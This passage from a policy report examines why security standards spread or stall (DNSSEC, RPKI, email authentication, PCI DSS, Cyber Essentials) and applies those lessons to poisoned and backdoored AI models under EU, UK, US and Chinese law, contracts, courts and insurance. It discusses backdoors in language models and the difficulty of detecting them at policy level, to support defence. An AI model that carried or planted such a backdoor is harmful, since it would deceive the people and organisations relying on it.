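Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled how a security protocol (a set of rules that computers follow when they communicate) gets started. An organisation adopts the protocol only if its own benefit exceeds its cost, *c*. The benefit depends on *x*, the fraction of organisations that have already adopted it:

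B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

M is the benefit to each organisation once everyone has adopted. The curve rises quickly at first and then flattens.

Suppose *M* = 5 and *c* = 3. If everyone adopts, each organisation ends up 2 better off. But when only 1% have adopted, the benefit is about 0.9, so an early adopter has a net loss of 2.1. The benefit doesn't reach 3 until about 13% have adopted. Adoption continues by itself above this tipping point, but until then organisations wait for others to adopt.

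Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a security protocol adopted. An authority can require everyone to adopt it, or only enough organisations to reach the tipping point. It can also subsidise the cost. In this example, reducing *c* from 3 to 2 would lower the tipping point to about 4%. Developers can bundle the protocol with something that is useful immediately, or design it to work well inside a single organisation. A group of organisations can also agree to adopt it together. SSH, a protocol for controlling computers remotely, spread without much outside help because an organisation got most of the benefit from using it on its own machines.

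Protocols that prove who sent a message have an extra difficulty, because the recipient of an unsigned message can't tell a forgery from a message sent by an honest sender who hasn't adopted signatures. The recipient has to either accept unsigned messages and let forgeries through, or reject them and cut off honest senders. Anyone who downloads an unsigned AI model faces the same choice.

### Signing the internet's address book

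In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. A server would store the false address and send users to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to these entries, became a proposed standard in 1997 and reached a stable version in 2005.

Ozment and Schechter expected a mix of subsidies, partial mandates and bundling to make DNSSEC widespread, though they didn't predict how soon. DNSSEC still isn't widespread. In 2025, 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures and 36% of lookups went through servers that check them, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. A user is protected only when the domain is signed and the lookup server checks the signatures.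 TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that only 0.54% of queries to Cloudflare's public lookup service were validated from end to end in September 2026.

APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) attributes DNSSEC's limited adoption to economics. Domain owners and server operators pay for it, but the benefit goes to users, whose software usually can't tell whether anyone checked the signatures. A rival protocol, TLS, proves that a browser has reached the right website and encrypts the connection. The website pays for TLS, and its own visitors benefit. TLS now protects more than 97% of web requests on one large platform, so DNSSEC has less to offer.

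TLS also needed help to spread. Visa and Mastercard got online merchants to use it by requiring it, but most other sites went without. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 server authentication certificates, compared with 40 million .com names. Certificates then cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and free ones later helped make TLS routine.

DNSSEC has spread much further in the Netherlands. The Dutch registry offered the companies that sell .nl names a discount of €0.28 a year for each correctly signed domain, according to APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017). It tested the domains every day, according to *Measuring the Quality of DNSSEC Deployment*. By February 2023 about 60% of .nl domains were signed, whereas .com had about 7 million signed names, according to APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023). That is a small percentage of all .com names, which number well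 over 100 million. The discount was tiny, but a company managing thousands of domains could sign them for its customers and collect the discount on each one. According to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*, the registry later restricted the discount to secure, modern algorithms so that it rewarded good security as well as adoption.

Requiring adoption had narrower effects. More than 550 companies or brands run their own top-level domains and are contractually required to sign them with DNSSEC, but only about 5% also sign their matching .com names, according to *Realities in DNSSEC Deployment*. These organisations already had access to the necessary skills, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the gap.

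Maintenance probably explains part of why some standards spread and others stalled. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* reports that in an August 2026 check of 905 domains, 33.8% of non-US government domains used DNSSEC, compared with 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains and 2.9% of sports brands' domains. The sample wasn't random, but the results suggest that a lack of engineering skill isn't the main obstacle. Domain owners have to keep replacing their keys, and a mistake can make a website unreachable. Several national registries have automated this work, but the registry for .com can't do so without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system.

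### Networks that reject false routes

RPKI has spread much faster. Internet networks announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and a network that announces somebody else's block, by accident or on purpose, can divert traffic meant for that block. RPKI lets the holder of a block publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject any announcement that conflicts with the record.

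The main RPKI specification dates from 2012. Signed records first covered a majority of routes in IPv4, the older and more widely used addressing system, on 1 May 2024, according to LACNIC's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). The share of valid routes reached 60.3% in February 2026, up about six percentage points from a year earlier, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026).

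RPKI avoids the problem with unsigned messages because networks generally reject only announcements that contradict a record, so holders who haven't adopted it can stay connected. Once large networks reject false announcements, a holder who publishes a record gets protection immediately, without waiting for most other holders to join. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that Sparkle, a major international carrier, started rejecting false announcements in February 2026, following Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada.

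It is harder to prove that these rejections caused the growth in records. The share of covered routes had risen steadily for four years by May 2024, according to the Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, so no single network's decision stands out. Kentik, a network monitoring company, found that some later growth was sudden, with China creating records for the vast majority of its routes within weeks.

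In tests by Kentik (2025), invalid announcements spread less widely than before, and the company credits RPKI with helping to reduce major disruptions. Address holders pay to create and maintain records, network operators pay to check them, and both groups and their customers benefit.

RPKI also created a new way to cause an outage. In January 2024 a hacker used the stolen password "ripeadmin" to log into Orange España's registry account and alter its records, which led other networks to reject many of the company's genuine routes. Honest mistakes also cause problems. More than 6,000 invalid routes appear on any given day, with no meaningful decline, according to the Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes*. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right* (2026) describes several other kinds of attack that get past RPKI because it checks only the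 origin of a route.

### Mailbox providers set a condition

Email had a similar problem with forged senders. Engineers developed SPF, which lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, and DKIM, which signs messages. DMARC builds on both and lets a domain's owner tell recipients what to do with mail that fails the checks. In 2015, about a decade after work on SPF began, 40% of the million most popular domains used SPF and only 1% used DMARC, which was published that year.

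In *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, Hu, Peng and Wang (2017) asked email administrators why many domains don't publish anti-spoofing records. They contacted administrators at 4,000 domains and got nine participants, too few to measure how common any view was, but the answers fit the model well. One administrator said that publishing the records mainly protects other providers' customers, and two said that domains generally faced no penalty for not doing so.

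In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail from February 2024. AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* reports that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. According to Proofpoint, Microsoft began enforcing similar rules in May 2025, and Google began fully rejecting non-compliant mail that November. Senders still paid for the work and recipients still got much of the benefit, but senders who refused now risked not reaching their customers' inboxes.

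Many senders did only what was required. IRONSCALES's *Google's November 2025 DMARC Crackdown* explains that Google's rule accepts a DMARC policy of "none", which doesn't ask recipients to block anything. DMARCguard's *Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft DMARC Requirements* (2026) found that 30.4% of 5.49 million domains had a DMARC record, but only 6.0% had one telling recipients to reject failing mail. Both companies sell email security and have an interest in pointing out gaps.

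The rule still had a practical benefit beyond compliance, because once honest bulk senders authenticate their messages, a mailbox provider can treat unauthenticated bulk mail as suspicious without losing much legitimate mail. However, criminals can authenticate mail from domains they own, so a drop in unauthenticated mail doesn't mean an equal drop in fraud.

### Card networks and the yearly assessment

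The card networks have had more power over merchants. A shop that wants to take cards has to accept their terms, which include PCI DSS. The shop pays for the controls, while cardholders and banks share the benefit of fewer stolen card numbers. The networks have kept up this pressure since the standard appeared in 2004, and Verizon counts 11 updates to it. The latest major version, which introduced the customised approach, had a compliance deadline of 31 March 2025.

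Getting businesses to accept the standard was easier than getting them to keep following it. In Verizon's regular reports, the share of organisations meeting every requirement fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report key insights* (2024) found that only about half of organisations could sustain regular testing of their networks and applications.

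Passing an assessment shows only that a company complied at the time, "for the selected sample of sites, devices, and systems checked", according to an earlier Verizon report quoted by Digital Transactions. In that report, 80% of organisations failed an interim assessment.

These figures suggest that even powerful gatekeepers struggle to make companies maintain their defences between inspections. They don't show that PCI DSS failed to improve security, because a company that misses a single control isn't fully compliant but may still be much safer than it was before the standard. Compliance rates also can't measure how much card theft the standard prevented.

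### A buyer that changed its mind

The US government tried to use its purchasing power to improve software security. An executive order in May 2021 promoted software bills of materials (SBOMs) and other secure practices. Memoranda in 2022 and 2023 told federal agencies to obtain statements from their suppliers that they had followed NIST's guidance in developing their software, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Suppliers paid for the paperwork, while agencies stood to gain safer software and, where they also had an SBOM, a quicker way to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affected them.

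On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew both memoranda, calling the requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Each agency now sets its own requirements. ABI Research's *Trump Administration Revokes Biden's Software Self-Attestation Mandate and Curtails Its SBOM Requirements* describes the change as a setback for SBOMs as well.

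The complaint that the attestation was burdensome is debatable. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the industry group SAFECode "didn’t find the attestation especially burdensome" and mainly objected that it covered too few practices. But Lipner is describing firms with mature security programmes, and a small supplier could have found the attestation much harder.

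The word "unproven" is fairer, because a supplier's statement about its own practices is weak evidence that its software is safe, and counting such statements wouldn't show how many products came with an accurate SBOM. The policy did give suppliers a reason to start, but its withdrawal gave those that had waited a reason to delay under future policies too.

### Do certified firms suffer fewer losses?

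Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme has the most direct evidence on losses. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that certified firms were 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified firms. It also reports that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving third parties.

The 92% figure doesn't show how much the certificate itself helps, because careful firms may be more likely to get one. If careful firms made 8 claims per 1,000 policies, careless firms made 100, and only the careful firms got certified, certified firms would make 92% fewer claims even if certification changed nothing. The scheme probably does help, since its five basic controls address common attacks. To find out how much, researchers would need to compare similar firms with and without certification, or the same firms before and after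 it.

A certified firm pays for its own controls and gets much of the benefit, which should make adoption easier than for DNSSEC, but uptake has been slow. Ten years after the scheme's 2014 launch, just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

Growth has since picked up. The scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates in the year to March 2025, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, and 46,245 in the year to June 2026, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). CyberSmart puts coverage at about 52% of large employers but only 1.4% of micro firms. The government's survey put it at 35% for large firms, but relied on respondents knowing whether they were certified.

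### Which methods would work against poisoning

As with these earlier problems, users often can't see a poisoned model's faults, and much of the benefit of preventing poisoning goes to people other than those who prevent it. A few platforms also have a lot of influence. Hugging Face could require signatures on uploaded models, much as Gmail required authentication from bulk senders. Making signing automatic could also avoid much of the maintenance that discouraged DNSSEC users.

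Model-sharing sites and cloud companies could follow RPKI's gentler approach by rejecting files whose signatures don't match while still accepting unsigned ones. Signing would then immediately protect a publisher against altered copies. The platforms would first have to deal with signing mistakes, since fewer than a quarter of the signatures that Schorlemmer and colleagues found on Hugging Face in 2023 were valid. Rejecting the rest would probably have blocked many honest publishers.

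| Earlier method | What made it work | Closest use against poisoning | What doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts for signed .nl names | Automatic daily tests | Lower hosting fees for signed models | A valid signature doesn't show that a model is clean |
| Rejection of false internet routes | Large networks check every announcement | Rejection of models with invalid signatures | A poisoned original has a valid signature |
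| Authentication rules for bulk email | Senders need access to inboxes | Signing rules on model-sharing sites | Publishers can move to another site |
| PCI DSS contracts | Merchants need to take cards | Security terms in contracts for AI products | No equivalent contract reaches every model publisher |
| Cyber Essentials | A short list of basic controls | A basic certificate for firms that fine-tune models | Five general controls won't reveal a backdoor |

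The biggest difference with AI poisoning is the lack of a reliable test. A mailbox provider can check a DKIM signature automatically, and the Dutch registry could confirm that a domain was signed before paying the discount. Nobody can run a similar check for backdoors in a large language model. If platforms put the same pressure on model publishers, they would get more signatures and better records, but not necessarily fewer poisoned models. The email rules also suggest that many publishers would do the minimum, and would probably describe their training data in one line if a platform accepted that.

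Poisoning also changes faster than the attacks that DNSSEC and RPKI address. A signature that exposes a false address is as useful now as it was in the 1990s, so a standard that takes 12 years to reach half of its users can still be worth having. Signing and record-keeping rules could still be useful after such a slow rollout, but a required backdoor scanner might be obsolete long before the rollout ended. PCI DSS has been revised regularly, though many companies have struggled to keep up with its requirements.

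No single organisation controls access to AI development as the card networks control access to card payments. If one site refuses a model, the publisher can upload it elsewhere. The fake career profiles in the recruitment example never pass through a model-sharing site. The companies that run AI assistants have more control over retrieval poisoning because they decide which web pages their products use. But a website's TLS certificate proves only which site a page came from, so the false airline numbers that criminals planted on hacked government and university websites could have appeared on pages with valid certificates.

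Ozment and Schechter's model suggests that a temporary mandate might be enough to bring model signing to its tipping point, because signing becomes more useful as more publishers sign and more users check. Vetting training data has no obvious tipping point. The invented model seller in the earlier example would still end up 1 million euros worse off if all its competitors vetted their data too. Hu and colleagues describe the same situation for domains that don't handle email, where the owner's costs and benefits stay the same however many others adopt the protocols.

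If a temporary mandate for vetting ended, the company would therefore have a financial reason to stop. The vetting would continue only if customers, insurers or the law kept up the pressure. The card networks have kept up theirs for more than two decades, whereas the US government abandoned its software rule in less than four years.

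## What do laws, public buyers, courts and insurers add?

The firmest legal duty to prevent poisoning comes from the EU AI Act and falls on the company that sells the finished product. From December 2027, the recruitment firm will have to make its system resilient against outsiders who try to alter its results. The publisher of the open model that the firm downloaded will not have that duty, because a model on its own is not a high-risk system.

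### Article 15(5) and the firm it binds

Article 15(5) requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Recital 76, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, assigns this work to the providers of high-risk systems. The recruiters who use the firm's product have lighter duties, such as following its instructions and monitoring how it performs.

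In 2024 the law firm Lewis Silkin observed that the Act does little to explain what "appropriate" means, and suggested NIST's taxonomy of attacks as a place to start. A voluntary American document could therefore influence how a European company meets a legal duty. The Act also directs the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that provision doesn't mention cybersecurity.

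A harmonised standard would settle much of this. The European Commission says that if it cites the finished version of prEN 18282, the standard will include an annex matching each legal requirement to a clause. If the firm had followed those clauses, an authority that thought the firm's defences were too weak would have to prove it.

For hiring systems, Article 43 of the Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without requiring an outside check before the product goes on sale. The presumption of conformity would therefore rest at first on the provider's own claim.

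The fines are also modest for a small company. A provider that breaks Article 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for a small firm. If the recruitment firm's turnover is €2 million, it risks at most €60,000. With a one in twenty chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €3,000, which would not pay for much testing. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which probably matters more than the fine to a firm with only one product.

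Makers of regulated products that contain AI have a stronger reason to use the standards. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the cybersecurity standard is late, the manufacturer has to pay for an outside assessment even if every other standard is ready.

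### A code of practice for the largest models

A different part of the Act covers the companies that pre-train general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't mention poisoning. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

These providers can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, according to the text of Article 55 published by activeMind.legal. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a "small number" according to the European Commission. The chapter includes checking training data for signs of tampering as one of several protections against insiders. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it complies in some other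 adequate way.

The Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which have to pass a formal legal check, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code as offering it too. The code went through a separate, quicker process, so signing it gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the company still has to make that case. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to assess whether the code covers the legal obligations and to publish its conclusion, which should make the code more reliable as evidence but doesn't shift the burden of proof.

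Providers of smaller general-purpose models mainly have documentation and copyright duties, and the Act exempts many open models from part of the documentation. The model the recruitment firm downloaded is probably in this group.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as smart locks, routers and password managers. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, its article on high-risk AI applies from 11 December 2027. That is nine days after the recruitment firm's duties under the AI Act begin.

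A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers it. The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act, where it has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that such systems must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

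This might seem to let a maker get around the poisoning rules by documenting its encryption and software updates without ever examining its training data. The AI Act's recitals are meant to prevent that by calling for the maker's risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act to consider AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties, so much will depend on what authorities expect to find in the declaration.

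The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of generic principles for managing security from design to decommissioning, with more than 30 other standards in preparation. It came out 21 months after the Commission requested it, while the AI cybersecurity standard will have taken more than three and a half years if it appears on time. Engineers have practised secure software development for decades, which probably made agreement easier. But generic principles are unlikely to settle how many poisoned examples a tester should plant.

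The recruitment firm may not be able to use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers online services mainly where they support a product's function. A ranking service that runs entirely on the firm's website probably falls outside it.

### Britain, the United States and China

Britain has kept its AI security rules voluntary, and nobody can be fined for ignoring the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The code lists data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. It requires developers that choose to follow it to assess any outside provider they use ("shall"), and recommends that they make sure the provider follows the code too ("should"), as quoted in ETO's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*.

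British regulators can still act under other laws. For example, the data protection regulator may have powers to act if poisoned training data includes personal information. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends minimum security duties to more organisations, including companies that manage other organisations' IT. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* suggests that the duties could cover parts of the AI supply chain. They depend on an organisation's role in important services, so they might apply to a company that runs AI for a hospital but probably not to the recruitment firm.

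The United States has no general federal duty to defend an AI system against poisoning. NIST's taxonomy and its Cyber AI Profile are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that lets the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework works like licensing in practice, partly because the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests check for backdoors, and other developers can't learn from them.

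Members of Congress have made three proposals that would go further, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Likely effect on poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | No binding rule on poisoning; evaluations could include it |
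| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator could make approval depend on poisoning tests |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could inspect training data; a victim of a backdoor might be able to claim compensation |

The last of these would change incentives most, because a developer would have to consider losses that currently fall on other people. It could also cover harm from a backdoor the developer didn't know about. But all three proposals concern the most advanced models, so the small open model in the recruitment example probably wouldn't be covered.

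China has gone furthest in setting numerical rules for training data. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, which requires providers of generative AI services to sample each source before collecting from it and to reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025, and a companion, GB/T 45652-2025, covers the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data. Both are formally voluntary, but officials draw on such requirements when deciding whether a public chatbot may register, so providers have little choice but to comply.

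China's 5% limit mainly keeps out content that the government prohibits, and it would do very little against a backdoor. Even if all 250 poisoned documents in the largest Souly training set had come from one source that supplied 1% of the data, they would have made up only 0.016% of that source, and a reviewer might not have recognised them as harmful. China's approach does show that a government can get companies to check their data quickly.

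### What buyers can put in a contract

A government can require protection from its suppliers without regulating other companies. Britain has required Cyber Essentials for some central government contracts since 2014. In the United States, section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and lists data poisoning among the supply-chain risks to cover. If the Pentagon writes the framework into its contracts, developers that want defence work will have to comply, and their civilian customers could benefit from the same training checks. Purchasing rules are easier to introduce than laws but easier to withdraw, as the White House did with its software attestations.

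Private buyers can ask for more specific terms. Penningtons Manches Cooper recommends warranties on data integrity, rights to audit the supplier, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a clause on who pays if the system causes harm. The recruitment firm's clients could demand all of these. Since no test can show that a large language model has not been poisoned, a warranty would mainly settle who bears the loss. It would still give the firm a reason to vet its data, as long as the firm had enough money to pay a claim. The firm can't get the same promise from the publisher of a free model, because their only contract is a licence that probably disclaims all liability.

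### How courts treat a standard

Following a standard seldom guarantees a company protection from liability in US courts. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examined 107 cases in which industry standards were relevant to liability. They found that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable.

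They found the cases through keyword searches of Westlaw, a legal database, and read the results to pick out those that discussed standards in substance. Hurwitz and a research assistant summarised the cases. Hurwitz then used ChatGPT to look for further patterns in the material and draft two parts of the article, which Hurwitz revised. The sample is not comprehensive and is too small for statistical analysis. Some citations are careless, and one footnote merges the names of two unrelated cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe*. The main finding is more reliable than the details of any single case because it fits long-established legal doctrine.

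Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to suggest drug doses, and a backdoor in the tool causes an overdose. The patient sues the company that built it for negligence, and the company proves that it followed EN 304 223. The jury must decide whether the company took reasonable care. It could treat compliance with the standard as evidence of care and still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. The best-known precedent is *The T.J. Hooper* from 1932, in which tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs had no radio, but the court held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

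Product liability cases focus on the product instead of the company's conduct, and states disagree about whether compliance with a standard matters. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that a manufacturer can't use compliance to show that a design is free of defects. Other courts admit such evidence and let the jury weigh it. Under *Church Insurance*, a standard may show what was feasible in a design defect case, but it is largely irrelevant to a manufacturing defect, where the product departs from its intended design. A backdoor could arguably be a manufacturing defect, because the developer never intended it. The developer could then be liable however carefully it had followed the standard. A court would first have to decide whether an AI system is a product or a service.

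Several other findings bear on poisoning:

- A later standard doesn't prove what a company knew earlier. One court refused to accept a 1975 engineering standard as proof of what the industry knew in 1974. Another allowed a later standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible. A 2027 poisoning standard could be used in the second way against a model released in 2025.
- The standard has to fit the defendant. Courts have rejected workplace safety rules in cases against manufacturers because those rules apply to employers. AI companies will probably have similar arguments over whether a duty belonged to the model's developer or to the company that deployed it.
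- A false claim of compliance can create liability of its own. In *Herrera v. Sherrill*, a court let experts testify that a company had advertised compliance with a standard without testing for it. A seller that advertises EN 304 223 but never checks its data would take the same risk.

Legislatures can give compliance more weight. In Texas, a manufacturer that meets certain federal safety standards gets a presumption in its favour, but the injured person can rebut it by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public. This kind of rule suits poisoning fairly well because it rewards companies for adopting a standard but leaves them open to liability if they keep relying on it after it is widely known that attackers can beat it.

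Hurwitz and Lu also note that the presumption in the EU AI Act concerns regulatory compliance and doesn't automatically decide a claim for compensation. The new Product Liability Directive will change European claims over products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it failed to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm the claimant suffered. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, and excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

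Neither system would do much for an applicant who loses a job to the holder of a worthless certificate. The loss is purely financial, so the directive doesn't cover it and US negligence law often doesn't compensate it. The applicant would also have to find out about the poisoning. Even in cases of physical harm, lawsuits may be slow to clarify the law because companies can settle. The parties to a prominent case against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could rule on how product liability applies.

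### What insurers can and can't price

Insurance is a promising way to keep a standard current, because insurers have a direct interest in preventing losses and can change their terms every year. Some have started to address poisoning explicitly. In October 2024, AXA XL announced an addition to its cyber policies that covers data poisoning for businesses that build their own generative AI. But Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

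A company's cyber policy could therefore pay to rebuild a poisoned model while its liability policy excludes the harm the model did to other people. This coverage would encourage the company to keep backups but give it less help with the losses that matter most to everyone else.

Insurers usually ask applicants about security measures such as multi-factor authentication, backups and software updates. They can check the answers and compare them with years of claims. They have no comparable record for poisoning, because few losses are known and victims may never discover the cause. An insurer could give the recruitment firm a discount for recording where its data came from, but would have to guess how much the records reduce the risk. Insurance may become more useful once court or regulatory cases start costing companies money, so it is mostly a supplement to the other forms of pressure and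 depends on them.

### Should governments make the standard compulsory?

The economic case for requiring protection by law is fairly strong. A law could make the hypothetical model seller pay for protection that mostly benefits others, and would stop careless competitors from undercutting its prices. Companies would also have one set of requirements to plan around instead of a different questionnaire from every customer.

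Opponents reply that a compulsory standard would preserve what was known when it was written. China's percentage limit is a good example. Supporters can answer that Article 15(5) avoids this by requiring a result without naming a technique, and that laws can change quickly. The EU adopted the Omnibus just over seven months after proposing it, which is shorter than CEN-CENELEC's delay in opening its enquiry on the cybersecurity standard. But the Omnibus mostly postponed and simplified duties that companies found burdensome, and a proposal to add expensive new tests would face much more opposition.

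A second objection is that companies will produce paperwork without improving security. Maven Central, for example, requires signing, but many of its signatures are invalid. Requiring companies to do things an assessor can verify, such as keeping dated records of their sources, answers this objection better than relying on courts. Courts do check whether a certificate was deserved when someone gets hurt, but that helps only if the victim can trace the injury to the model.

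Mandatory requirements may also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of a compliance department over many products. The Omnibus partly addresses this by letting small and medium-sized firms meet some quality management requirements in a simplified way, but that doesn't make poisoning tests cheaper. Requiring developers to test their base models would help small firms more, though the rule would need a size or revenue threshold to exempt volunteers who publish free models.

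### Why legal force makes revision harder

The presumption of conformity gives companies a reason to adopt a standard, but also a reason to keep using an old edition. Suppose the Commission cites the first edition of the cybersecurity standard in 2027 and researchers find a way around one of its tests in 2028. JTC 21 might need until 2030 to publish a second edition, which would carry no presumption until the Commission had checked and cited it. Until then, a firm would keep its legal protection if it kept using the defeated test, but might have to justify replacing it with a better one.

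An authority could try to overturn the presumption, or a government could object to the standard. Either would take time and evidence, and assessors and companies that had invested in the old test would have reasons to resist. ETSI can revise a voluntary standard like EN 304 223 without a legal check. A customer can then demand the new edition in its next contract, but the supplier can refuse because the standard is voluntary.

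The AI Act also discourages improvement more directly. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that further units of the same type and model can be sold without new certification if the design is unchanged. If the recruitment firm launches before December 2027 and later suspects a backdoor, it may need to replace the base model and retrain. If an authority regarded that as a significant change, the repair would make the product subject to the full set of duties, whereas leaving the suspect model in place would not.
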